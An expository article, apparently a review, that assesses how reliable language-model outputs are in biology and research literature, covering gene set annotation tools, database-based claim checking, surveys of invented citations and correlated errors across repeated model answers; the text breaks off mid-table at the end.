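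Model-written facts can also enter an analysis as numbers. *Embeddings from language models are good learners for single-cell data analysis* describes a method in which GPT-3.5 writes a description of each gene and a program turns the descriptions into numbers for later calculations. The researchers compared several models on random samples of 20 proteins and 20 of the roughly 30,000 genes. Even if all 20 gene descriptions were right, the sample would be consistent with an error rate of 14%, or about 4,200 wrong descriptions.

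### Naming what a group of genes does

Many experiments end with a list of genes, such as those that became more active after a drug treatment, and biologists want to know what the genes have in common. The standard method, enrichment analysis, compares the list with sets of genes that curators have grouped by function, mainly in a database called the Gene Ontology. If a set contains 100 of 20,000 genes, a random list of 50 genes will include 0.25 of them on average. The probability that it includes six or more is about two in ten million, so an overlap that large is still convincing after correcting for testing thousands of sets.

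Enrichment analysis can find only functions that curators have already recorded. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, asked five language models to name the function shared by a set of genes from memory, explain the choice and state their confidence. GPT-4 recovered the curated name or a broader version of it for 73% of the Gene Ontology sets. The standard for a match was generous, since a name passed if it was closer in meaning to the right name than to 95% of the 11,943 names in that part of the database. Almost 600 other names could therefore fit better than the right one.

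The researchers also gave the models sets of randomly chosen genes, which should have no common function. GPT-4 declined to name 87% of them, and enrichment analysis found nothing significant in a similar share, 85%. Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct were falsely confident about random sets, which could lead a researcher to look for a mechanism that doesn't exist. All these models are now old, and *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) reports that newer and larger models are generally better at recognizing gene questions with no valid answer, though most do better on questions about gene synonyms than about chromosome locations.

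Hu and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on 300 gene sets from real experiments. For 260 of these, enrichment analysis found no significant function whose genes overlapped with the set by at least 10%. GPT-4 confidently named a function for 97 of the 260. A model could be most useful for sets like these, but its answers for them are also the hardest to check.

Four scientists searched the literature for every fact in 403 sentences that GPT-4 wrote to explain the names it gave 20 experimental gene sets. They could fully verify 88% of the sentences. Most of the others were speculation, but 15 assigned a gene the wrong function. For example, GPT-4 wrote that WDTC1 helps regulate cell division and cell death, but its known role is in fat formation and obesity. True sentences about individual genes don't prove that the proposed name is right, because the genes may be on the same list for unrelated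 reasons.

In *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to the prompt could produce completely different lists of functions. The GPT models they tested rarely found the most precise function and couldn't supply reliable p-values. The Gene Ontology's maintainers still recommend established statistical methods for summarizing gene sets (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*).

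### GeneAgent

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, combined the two approaches by having a program look up the model's claims. It works in four stages:

1. **Generation.** GPT-4 proposes a name for the shared function and writes an explanation.
2. **Self-verification.** The program breaks this output into short claims, such as that certain genes take part in a particular kind of cell signaling. It uses the gene names to search 18 databases, and GPT-4 reads the results and marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.
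3. **Modification.** GPT-4 revises the name and the explanation, and the program checks the new version.
4. **Summarization.** GPT-4 uses the reports from these checks to write the final answer.

The researchers tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets and blocked the databases that contained the answers. GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims and could look up nearly all of them. Human reviewers examined its decisions on 132 claims from ten sets.

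| Decision | All claims | Claims that humans reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 84% | 67% |
| Partially supported | 1% | 11% |
| Refuted | 8% | 21% |
| No clear decision | 7% | 1% |

The reviewers judged 92% of the decisions correct, meaning that they matched the evidence the program had retrieved. The figure therefore measures how well GPT-4 read the database entries, not whether the decisions were true. The reviewed claims also had a much higher share of refutations than the full set.

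GeneAgent revised its output for 703 gene sets, but the names improved only modestly. On a stricter measure of similarity than Hu and colleagues used, the right answer ranked in the top 2% of candidates for 61% of GeneAgent's names, compared with 54% of names from GPT-4 alone. For the top 10%, the figures were 76.9% and 74.5%, a difference of 26 gene sets. Many of the revisions may have corrected the explanation without changing the name.

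Another result looks stronger, but the test behind it is partly circular. When GPT-4 listed functions for 56 gene sets with the help of GeneAgent's verification reports, 81% of the listed functions matched ones that enrichment analysis found significant, compared with 56% when it had only the gene names. The tool g:Profiler supplied the list of significant functions and was also one of the sources GeneAgent could consult for its reports.

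GeneAgent runs on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and several newer systems do similar work. *Gene-R1* (2025) trains small open models to analyze gene sets, and *BRAINCELL-AID* (2025) uses a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on mouse gene sets. In *BIOGEN* (2025), a system for studying antibiotic resistance, access to literature and protein databases cut the rate of unsupported outputs from 10% to zero. That test checked whether outputs had traceable sources, which may still not support the claims.

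The improvement is clearer in a clinical system from October 2026. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports that the system agreed with reference answers on the meaning of small DNA variants 89.9% of the time, compared with 49.4% for the best competing system. On the harder question of how well the evidence links a gene to a disease, the system agreed with the reference answers 53.0% of the time, compared with 35.5%.

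### Copying facts from a text

Language models also help fill databases. In *MEDAKA*, Sengupta, Selby and colleagues (2025) collected about 13,000 drug leaflets from Ireland's medicines regulator and used Llama 3.3 70B to extract side effects, ingredients, warnings and other facts. They processed each leaflet five times and kept the facts that appeared in at least three outputs. The resulting graph has 466,359 links.

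The researchers compared 3,549 of the extracted facts with the leaflets and found 96.6% correct, 2.5% partially correct and 0.9% wrong. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports similar accuracy for a different system. Of 6,014 links that a model had extracted from retrieved texts, 2.4% had some fault and 0.65% had no basis in the text.

Extracting a fact from a text is easier for a model than recalling it, because the answer is on the page. A model can read the leaflet for an obscure drug as easily as the leaflet for aspirin, but its recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in its training data. *Large Language Models, scientific knowledge and factuality* (Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven early models on fungi and the chemicals they produce, and found that the answers favored well-known names and were often wrong. An extracted fact is also easier to check,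 since a reviewer knows which page to compare it with.

Sengupta and colleagues checked ten leaflets for omissions and found that the model had missed 79 of 619 facts, or about 13%. A pharmacist who finds no warning in the graph therefore can't conclude that the leaflet has none. At an error rate of 0.9%, the whole graph would also contain more than 4,000 wrong links. Even if the extraction were perfect, the graph would reproduce any mistakes in the leaflets.

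Facts are harder to extract from research papers than from leaflets, because a paper may mention two things together without claiming they are connected. *GraphMERT* (2025) gives the example of a model that recorded mammography as a method for diabetes because both words appeared in the same abstract.

Researchers often use a second model to find such errors, but the result depends heavily on which model they choose. GraphMERT evaluates a graph of 515,460 links that Qwen3-32B built. When Qwen3-32B judged the links, it rejected 31.4% of them (about 162,000), while Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 0.3% (about 1,500). In the MEDAKA test, however, a model's totals closely matched the human ones, with the model marking 24 facts wrong and the humans 34. Checking a fact against a leaflet is probably a clearer task than deciding whether a link is valid in general. Even with similar totals, the model and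 the humans may have marked different facts wrong.

### Checking the reasons behind a hypothesis

A database can't directly confirm a new hypothesis, but it may contain the facts on which the hypothesis rests. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, used this idea to build a hallucination detector called KnowHD. The program splits a model's reasoning into separate claims and searches older papers and a knowledge graph for evidence on each one. A language model then decides whether the evidence fully supports the claim. The groundedness of a hypothesis $h$ is the share of its claims that pass:

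$$g(h)=\frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}.$$

If a model gives five reasons for thinking that a chemical activates a gene and the program finds support for four, the score is 80%.

TruthHypo is a benchmark built to test whether well-grounded hypotheses are more often true. It contains 2,024 questions about pairs such as a chemical and a gene. For each pair, the model chooses one of three options, which are two kinds of relation, such as positive and negative correlation, and no relation. The relations come from papers published after the models' training data ended, and each relation had to be reported in more than one paper.

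GPT-4o answered 62% of the questions correctly from memory and 67% with access to older papers and the graph. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43% to 40% with the same material, so extra evidence can make a weak model less accurate. On questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61% of the time overall and 73% when groundedness was above 80%.

Xiong and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini produce five hypotheses per question and compared ways of choosing one. The table shows the share of correct choices.

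| Information available | Single answer | Most common of five | Best grounded of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 58.8% | 61.9% | 59.8% |
| Memory and graph | 58.7% | 60.6% | 61.5% |
| Memory and papers | 56.7% | 56.8% | 58.9% |
| All three | 59.9% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

Choosing the best-grounded hypothesis helped most when the model had both kinds of evidence, but taking the most common answer worked better when the model relied on memory. Switching to GPT-4o with the same evidence gave a larger gain than either selection method.

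In a final test, two experts compared 54 pairs of free-form hypotheses that differed widely in groundedness. They judged the better-grounded one more likely to be true 59% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.027 seems to treat their 108 judgments as independent, although the experts agreed on 80% of the pairs. Allowing for that agreement raises the p-value to about 0.06, so the evidence from this test is weak. Nobody had tested the hypotheses, so the experts were also judging plausibility rather than known truth.

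### When the database has no entry

A third of the TruthHypo questions have "no relation" as the right answer, which means only that the knowledge base lists no relation between the two items. If a model predicts a real relation that nobody has discovered yet, the benchmark counts it as an error. Any check against a database has this problem, because it can't distinguish a true claim missing from the database from a made-up one.

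How much a missing entry reveals depends on how complete the database is. Let $t$ be the share of a model's claims that are true, and $c$ the share of those true claims that the database contains. If the database contains no false claims, the probability that a claim without an entry is true is

$$\frac{t(1-c)}{t(1-c)+(1-t)}.$$

Suppose 70% of a model's claims are true. If the database contains 90% of the true ones, a claim without an entry has a 19% chance of being true, so rejecting it is sensible. If the database contains only half of the true ones, the chance is 54%, and a program that rejects every claim without an entry will discard more true claims than false ones.

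Database coverage varies widely. Aleksander and colleagues report that the Gene Ontology's reviewed collection has at least one function for 84% of human protein-coding genes, but only 47% have entries for all three things the database records: what a gene's product does, where in the cell it acts and which larger process it contributes to. An average of 43% of plant genes have any reviewed entry. The database also changes, so the same claim may pass a check against one release and fail against another. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, its curators added 768 terms and removed 4,173, mostly to simplify it.

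Wang and colleagues found that GeneAgent sometimes rejected a correct name because its databases were too limited, and sometimes approved a wrong one after consulting an unsuitable database. None of its three verdicts covers claims that the databases don't address, and KnowHD likewise gives no credit to a claim whether the evidence contradicts it or is missing. A separate label for missing evidence would help, because an analyst should drop a contradicted claim but may want to investigate an unrecorded one. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) describes an agent that interprets DNA variants, tries to disprove its own conclusions, and links each verdict to a specific piece of evidence.

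Database checks are most reliable when the list of valid answers is complete. *When Stability Fails* reports an experiment in which models picked genes from a table. Claude returned 20 nonexistent identifiers per run, while ChatGPT and Gemini returned none. The invented identifiers looked real and recurred from run to run, but a program can catch every one by comparing the answers with the table.

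Agreement with a database is also weaker evidence of accuracy if the model learned from that database. Aleksander and colleagues mention rBio, a biology model whose developers used the Gene Ontology to reward good answers during training. This may well make the model more accurate, but a later check against the Gene Ontology would not be an independent test.

### Unsupported hypotheses in the laboratory

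Some researchers see a benefit in claims that no database supports. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), which describes a system for generating chemistry hypotheses, argues that every new hypothesis is a kind of hallucination because nobody has observed it yet, so the task is to make models hallucinate things that are more likely to be true. Tiukova and colleagues similarly argue that an experiment can test a hallucinated hypothesis. A study cited by Xiong and colleagues gives this argument some support. In it, a language model proposed drug combinations for breast cancer, and laboratory experiments confirmed some of them.

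The argument uses the word "hallucination" too broadly, though. A model's suggestion that a drug might slow a tumor is a conjecture. If the model supports it with a trial that never took place, the invented evidence makes the conjecture look more promising than it is. Checking the supporting claims can catch the invented evidence without rejecting the idea for being new.

Laboratory tests also produce errors, so the quality of the hypotheses still matters. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 2% are true. If its experiments detect 80% of true effects and have a 5% false positive rate, they will produce 16 true positives and 49 false ones. Three-quarters of the apparent discoveries are then wrong, and the laboratory needs a second round of experiments to find out which. If checking the supporting claims first raises the share of true hypotheses to 10%, 1,000 tests will produce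 80 true positives and 45 false ones. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (2025), a review that also raises the possibility of useful hallucinations, calls for a measure of how far to trust research by AI agents, similar to statistical confidence.

### What expert reviewers catch

Experts can judge claims that a database doesn't cover, but their time is expensive. Wysocka and colleagues therefore have nonexperts first remove answers that are incoherent or don't address the question, and then have experts check the facts in the rest. This saves the experts time, but it leaves them with the fluent, relevant answers, in which errors are hardest to see.

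*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studied which errors experts notice. Ten scientists and engineers, recruited through a NASA research center, each asked a model 12 questions about three papers they had written. They first commented freely on the answers, then went through them again with a 34-question checklist.

All ten experts noticed without help that the model had misunderstood something in their papers. Only one noticed invented numbers, and only one noticed invented details in the references. With the checklist, eight found problems in the references. The experts evidently concentrated on the science and trusted the routine details. They also found the checklist tiring, so it may not be practical for long documents. The study counted how many experts noticed each type of error, so it doesn't measure the share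 of errors they caught. It also used a small open model, and stronger models may make different mistakes.

In an earlier round of the same study, the model expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction," then explained the noise using the wrong kind of sound source. The explanation was consistent with the wrong expansion, so a reader who didn't know the subject could easily have believed both.

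Reviewers who know less about a topic seem to miss more flaws. In *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*, curators scored definitions of scientific terms from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Human definitions averaged 4.07 and GPT-4's averaged 3.57. The gap was widest among reviewers confident in their judgment and disappeared among the least confident. The reported correlation between confidence and gap size is 0.97, but it probably rests on only five averages, one for each confidence level.

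Reviewers can make up for gaps in their knowledge by looking things up. In Hu and colleagues' study, the scientists could mark a sentence as verified only after finding published evidence for every fact in it, so a sentence about an unfamiliar gene couldn't pass just because it sounded right.

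## Nonexistent references in the research literature

Gene databases are incomplete, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a claim is false. References are easier to check because each one gives authors, a title, a journal and a year. A program can check whether millions of cited works exist without knowing anything about their subjects. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) audited the citations in conference papers for this reason. It counted only nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists.

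A search can fail to find a real reference because someone mistyped the title or because the work appeared in a small journal that the database doesn't cover. When invented references are rare, even a low false positive rate produces mostly false alarms. If 27 of 10,000 references are invented, and a program flags all of them along with 1% of the real ones, only about one in five flagged references will be invented.

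### Counting the excess

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three servers for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journals. The method has three steps:

1. Search for each title in two large catalogs of publications. Small differences in spelling still count as a match, and so does a title that is missing its subtitle. This step matched 95.1% of the references.
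2. Have GPT-4o-mini remove news articles, reports and other nonacademic items from the rest, extract the titles again in case a program misread them, and repeat the search. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. Search Google Scholar. Accept the reference if the paper itself turns up, or if at least three records mention the title.

The last rule accounts for real works that no catalog lists. It requires three mentions because Google Scholar sometimes creates an entry for an invented work based on a single paper that cites it.

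Some of the references still unmatched after these steps are real, so Zhao and colleagues compared the unmatched rate with its level before ChatGPT. That level had been fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022. If $u_0$ is the old rate and $u_t$ the rate in month $t$, the estimated share of invented references is roughly the excess, $\epsilon_t = u_t - u_0$. The probability that any one unmatched reference is invented is

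$$p_t=\frac{\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t+u_0}.$$

For example, if the unmatched rate rises from 0.3% to 0.7%, the excess is 0.4 percentage points and $p_t$ is 57%. The method estimates how many references are invented but does not identify which ones. As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and Zhao and colleagues report that the share the students judged invented was broadly consistent with $p_t$.

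The table gives the estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Main subjects | Share of references invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journals | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references, though the method is not that precise. The data end in August, and the researchers extrapolated the remaining months from a fitted growth curve. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they evidently multiplied the count from their 10% sample by ten. The estimate also assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. On the other hand, the lenient title matching probably misses some invented references, and the researchers excluded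 the 18% of references that had no title.

Language models probably caused most of the increase. Invented references were more common in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual papers. The invented references were spread across many papers, with few in each. Affected papers tended to have smaller teams and authors with fewer earlier publications.

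Existing safeguards caught few of the invented references. arXiv's moderators don't normally check reference lists, but the submissions they rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of the invented references got through moderation. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. This estimate excludes papers that journals rejected, including any rejected because of their references.

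### The Lancet audit

In May 2026, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published a narrower audit, *Fabricated citations*, in *The Lancet*. They examined 2.47 million papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), these papers had 125.6 million references, but their program checked only the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article.

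CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a program that compared each reference with the article that had its number. If the two didn't match, the program searched four databases for the title. A work found under another number was counted as a reference error, and one found in none of the databases was counted as fabricated. The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. They put the program's precision at 91%, so about one in 11 of the references it flagged may be a false alarm.

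Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that the number of fake citations rose from about 4 to 57 per 10,000 papers. The share of papers with at least one fake citation rose from 3.5 per 10,000 (one in 2,828) in 2023 to 36 per 10,000 (one in 277) in early 2026.

The rate was 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers. These rates probably count papers containing fabricated references, not the references themselves. Over the whole period, there were 11.4 such papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and the rates for reviews and other papers could average to 16.4 only if nearly all the papers were reviews.

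The Lancet count for late 2025 was about 1.3 fabricated references per 10,000 checked, far lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 27 per 10,000 for PubMed Central in August 2025. The main reason is probably that the Lancet count covered only references with a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so the program could find an invented reference only if a person or another program had given it a real article's identifier. Topaz and colleagues also didn't measure how many fabricated references their program missed, so their count is best read as a minimum.

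Possible causes other than AI are deliberate misconduct, changes in which journals the archive includes, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, 11 papers with the same two core authors contained 15 fabricated references in total. Paper mills can also use language models, so a case can involve both a paper mill and AI.

The timing doesn't fully settle the question either. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, and the researchers attribute the gap after ChatGPT's release to the usual 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. But a delay of 200 days would put the rise in mid-2023, and Zhao and colleagues found the same upturn in preprints, which appear with little delay. They suggest that AI search tools and research assistants, which add citations automatically, spread around mid-2024.

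### A commentary with untraceable sources

An invented reference can replace a real source. In September 2025, *PNAS* published a commentary on immune tissue in the membranes around the aging brain, which it retracted in July 2026. *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"; Li and Mei, 2026) reports that the commentary's two authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and hadn't checked the output before submitting. Most of the dozen or more references matched nothing in public databases. The commentary also included an AI-generated figure, which the journal prohibits.

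If the authors' account is right, they had chosen real papers but lost the references in a clerical step. An ordinary program can look up the article behind a PubMed identifier without guessing, but Copilot evidently produced plausible references instead. The commentary's argument may still be sound, but readers can't check it because they don't know which papers the authors meant.

Experts disagree about whether one invented reference is enough reason to retract a paper. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, think it is, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Topaz favors retraction when the references are central to the conclusions and correction when they are incidental. He notes that 91% of the affected papers had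 only one or two fabricated references. His example of a case for retraction is a paper on a urinary surgery technique, in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

Neither audit tested whether the affected papers' findings were wrong. A laboratory result doesn't depend on a citation in the introduction. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Hosseini and Resnik (2026) single out papers that use citations as data.

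### From a review to a guideline

Systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question and often pool their results, are the clearest example. Suppose three real trials each estimate a treatment's effect as 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. Pooling them gives an estimate of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.058 and a p-value of 0.083. Adding an invented fourth trial with an effect of 0.30 and the same standard error as the other trials raises the pooled estimate to 0.15 and lowers the p-value to 0.003. A committee writing a treatment guideline would then see strong evidence of an effect, although the real trials provide little.

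For this to happen, someone has to enter a result for a trial that doesn't exist. Reviewers who read every study will notice that one is missing. Reviewers who copy the numbers from an earlier review, or from a language model's summary of the literature, may not. The evidence for this path is strong at the beginning and thin at the end:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Papers contain invented references | Measured in both audits |
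| The references remain after peer review | Measured for bioRxiv preprints |
| Google Scholar lists the invented works | Measured, with a steep rise since 2024 |
| Other papers and systematic reviews cite them | Topaz reports some cases, without a count |
| A guideline makes a wrong recommendation | Inferred |
| A language model finds them in a search or learns them in training | Inferred |

A single citing paper can be enough to create a Google Scholar entry, so the rise in entries doesn't show that researchers are copying invented references from one another. But an entry makes the reference look real to the next person who searches for it, and to any AI system that uses the same index. Copying also makes an invented reference harder to detect, because Zhao and colleagues' program counts a reference as real once three records mention it.

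### What reference checks catch and miss

Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run automated reference checks before peer review, and some already do. Li and Mei report that a spokesperson for the *Science* journals told STAT that the journals use such tools and had found no invented references in their published papers. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspicious references back to their authors and usually rejects those in which more than a small proportion of the references are suspicious. arXiv has introduced its first penalties for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

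The checks are not yet routine everywhere. Blizovsky (2026) reports in *האקדמיות בארה"ב* ("The US Academies") that the US National Academies delayed a report in November 2026 because *Science* had found apparently fabricated sources in it. The report urged journals to retract flawed papers faster. Later that week, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) announced the corrected report in its headline and suggested there that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past." The two audits can't confirm that, because their data end in August 2025 and February 2026.

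A working link does not show that a reference is real. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health, and 35 of its 176 references were invented. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, a permanent link to an article, for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of these links led to real articles on unrelated subjects. An automated check therefore has to compare the cited title with the article at the link. Of the references on major depression, 6% were invented, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. If the difference reflects how much researchers have published on each disorder, references are least reliable on the subjects where an analyst most needs help finding them.

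A program can also look for features of the reference itself that suggest it was invented. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models and found that the invented ones tended to list fewer authors. A classifier trained on such features ranked an invented reference as more suspicious than a real one about 83% of the time, even for citations from models left out of its training. The classifier could help an editor decide which references to look up first, but it would raise far too many false alarms to justify rejecting a paper.

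Models connected to a literature search may invent fewer references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant, while DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none, but 34 of its 40 references were general mentions of guidelines, and reviewers could fully verify only three. A model can therefore have a low rate of invented references because its references are too vague to check.

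Even a perfect lookup shows only that a work exists. The paper may still contradict the sentence that cites it, or concern a different drug or species. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than invented references and much harder to detect, because someone has to read the paper and compare it with the claim. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* recommends making this comparison for every reference a model suggests.

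*Peer-reviewed by human experts* evaluates a language model's review of how training one limb strengthens the other. Most of the review's 62 references led to real documents, but the experts found so many wrong or missing citations that they didn't trust the review. The model had also listed several papers more than once, from different websites, as if they were separate studies. Every copy would pass a check that the reference exists. In the example with three trials, counting one of them twice lowers the p-value from 0.083 to 0.046.

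## Repeated answers and control questions as tests of the source

Researchers often check a language model's answer by asking again, rephrasing the question or asking a different model. The answers may agree because they all repeat the same mistake. Treating them as independent evidence can then make a claim look better supported than it is, just as counting one trial twice overstates the evidence for a treatment.

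A shared error is a mistake that recurs across repeated answers, rephrased prompts or different models. Suppose five voters are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are, which has probability

$$10\,(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+5\,(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5=0.058.$$

If five voters are each wrong 20% of the time and share every error, their majority is also wrong 20% of the time. Real sources probably share some errors but not all. If every voter gets the same 10% of questions wrong and their other errors are independent, the majority of five is wrong 11% of the time, and adding more voters cannot bring this below 10%.

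Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, warn that the theorem doesn't apply to a vote among causal discovery algorithms, because the algorithms use the same data and work on similar principles. Language models trained on much of the same text probably have a similar problem.

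Disagreement is easier to interpret, since at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. Tench and Demeester combine the graphs from several algorithms and ask an expert about connections on which the algorithms disagree. This worked better than choosing questions without regard to disagreement, although their main tests used a simulated expert with fixed accuracy. However, the expert is never asked about errors that all the algorithms share.

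### What ten answers are worth

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) measured how much information a model's repeated answers add. They asked seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 250 responses ten times under each of three prompts, which gave 52,500 judgments to compare with human labels.

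If $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgments of the same response, then $N$ judgments carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Zhang and Martinez calculated $\rho$ separately for correct and incorrect responses, so a model that was always right would not count as repeating itself. On the 150 questions with an even mix of correct and incorrect responses, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten judgments were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. As $N$ grows, $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so for any of these models even a thousand judgments would be worth less than two on these questions. The correlation had no clear relation to the size of the model.

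The researchers also simulated a model that accepts 15% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. The table compares a single judgment with the majority vote of ten judgments.

| Correlation between judgments | Accuracy of one judgment | Accuracy of majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

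Some statistical methods estimate a model's error rates from its repeated answers alone, which is useful when there are no human labels. Zhang and Martinez tested a standard version that assumes the answers are independent. Its 95% intervals for the share of incorrect responses that the model accepts missed the true figure in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Correlated answers are mostly unanimous, and the method counts unanimity as evidence of accuracy. A version that also estimates the correlation covered the true figure about 90% of the time on the evenly mixed questions, but its intervals were about 12 times as wide.

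Even the improved version requires a model that accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. In seven settings the models did not, and the method ranked the responses worse than chance. Swapping the two labels everywhere would leave the pattern of agreement unchanged, so repeated answers can't reveal that a source has its categories backward, but a few human labels can.

### The same error in other words

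Numerical answers are similar to those yes-or-no judgments in this respect. In their audit of regression priors, Zou and Liu subtracted the true coefficients from those in each reply to get a list of errors, one per variable, and calculated the correlation between lists. A correlation of 1 means two replies are too high and too low on the same variables, in the same proportions.

Repeating one prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave an average correlation between replies of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the benchmark. Across different wordings of the prompt, the average was 0.92 to 0.99. Averaging Gemini's replies to 20 repeats of the same question barely changed the displacement, which went from 1.15 to 1.16 on the semi-artificial California data and stayed at 0.72 on the diabetes data.

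Zou and Liu also had a model write 20 versions of the prompt and gave each one to Gemini three times, much as AutoElicit does with its hundred prompts. Averaging all 60 replies moved the prior center slightly closer to the truth on one benchmark and farther from it on two, as the next table shows.

| Benchmark | Error correlation across wordings | Displacement, original prompt | Displacement, average of 60 replies |
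|---|---|---|---|
| California, semi-artificial | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| Diabetes | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| New York | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Rounding seems to explain little of the agreement between replies. About 98% of the models' prior means were multiples of 0.05, and replies that use the same few round numbers will often match. But when Zou and Liu added random noise to undo the rounding, the correlation on the California data only fell from 0.990 to 0.989.

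A better explanation, at least for California, is that the models gave each variable's effect on its own instead of its effect with the others held fixed. When Zou and Liu removed the part of the errors in the direction of this difference, the correlations between models fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. Models from two companies can therefore agree because both correctly answered the wrong question, and a third may well do the same. A newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, made much smaller errors on these data (a displacement of 0.67 instead of 1.10), but they still had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the other two.

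In the stress test with random coefficients, the correlations stayed at 0.96 to 0.99 after the same adjustment, so the wrong question does not explain every case. The two models gave nearly identical answers based on the names, and therefore missed the random coefficients by nearly identical amounts.

These correlations are imprecise because each is calculated from only six to ten coefficients. For the two main models on the diabetes data, the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.99. Claude Opus 4.7 gave only three replies per benchmark and none on New York, while the 20 repetitions, the reworded prompts and nearly all the control questions used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. The audit did not compare two frontier models. Zou and Liu expect frontier models' errors to be correlated too, but they do not present this as a result.

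Repeating a question is still useful because a few repetitions can expose random variation between replies. In one of the audit's experiments, priors based on a single reply made predictions up to 80% worse than the standard normal prior did, partly because the sizes and standard deviations changed from one reply to the next.

### Multiplying priors

An analyst with several priors for one coefficient has to combine them. Some schemes that use several AI agents multiply the distributions, which is correct if each is an independent measurement of the coefficient. If $K$ priors have the same standard deviation $s$, their product has standard deviation $s/\sqrt K$.

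Suppose the true coefficient is 0, and a model gives 20 priors, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 and all centered on 0.4 because of a shared error. Their product has a standard deviation of $0.3/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.067.

| Priors multiplied | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Distance from center to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
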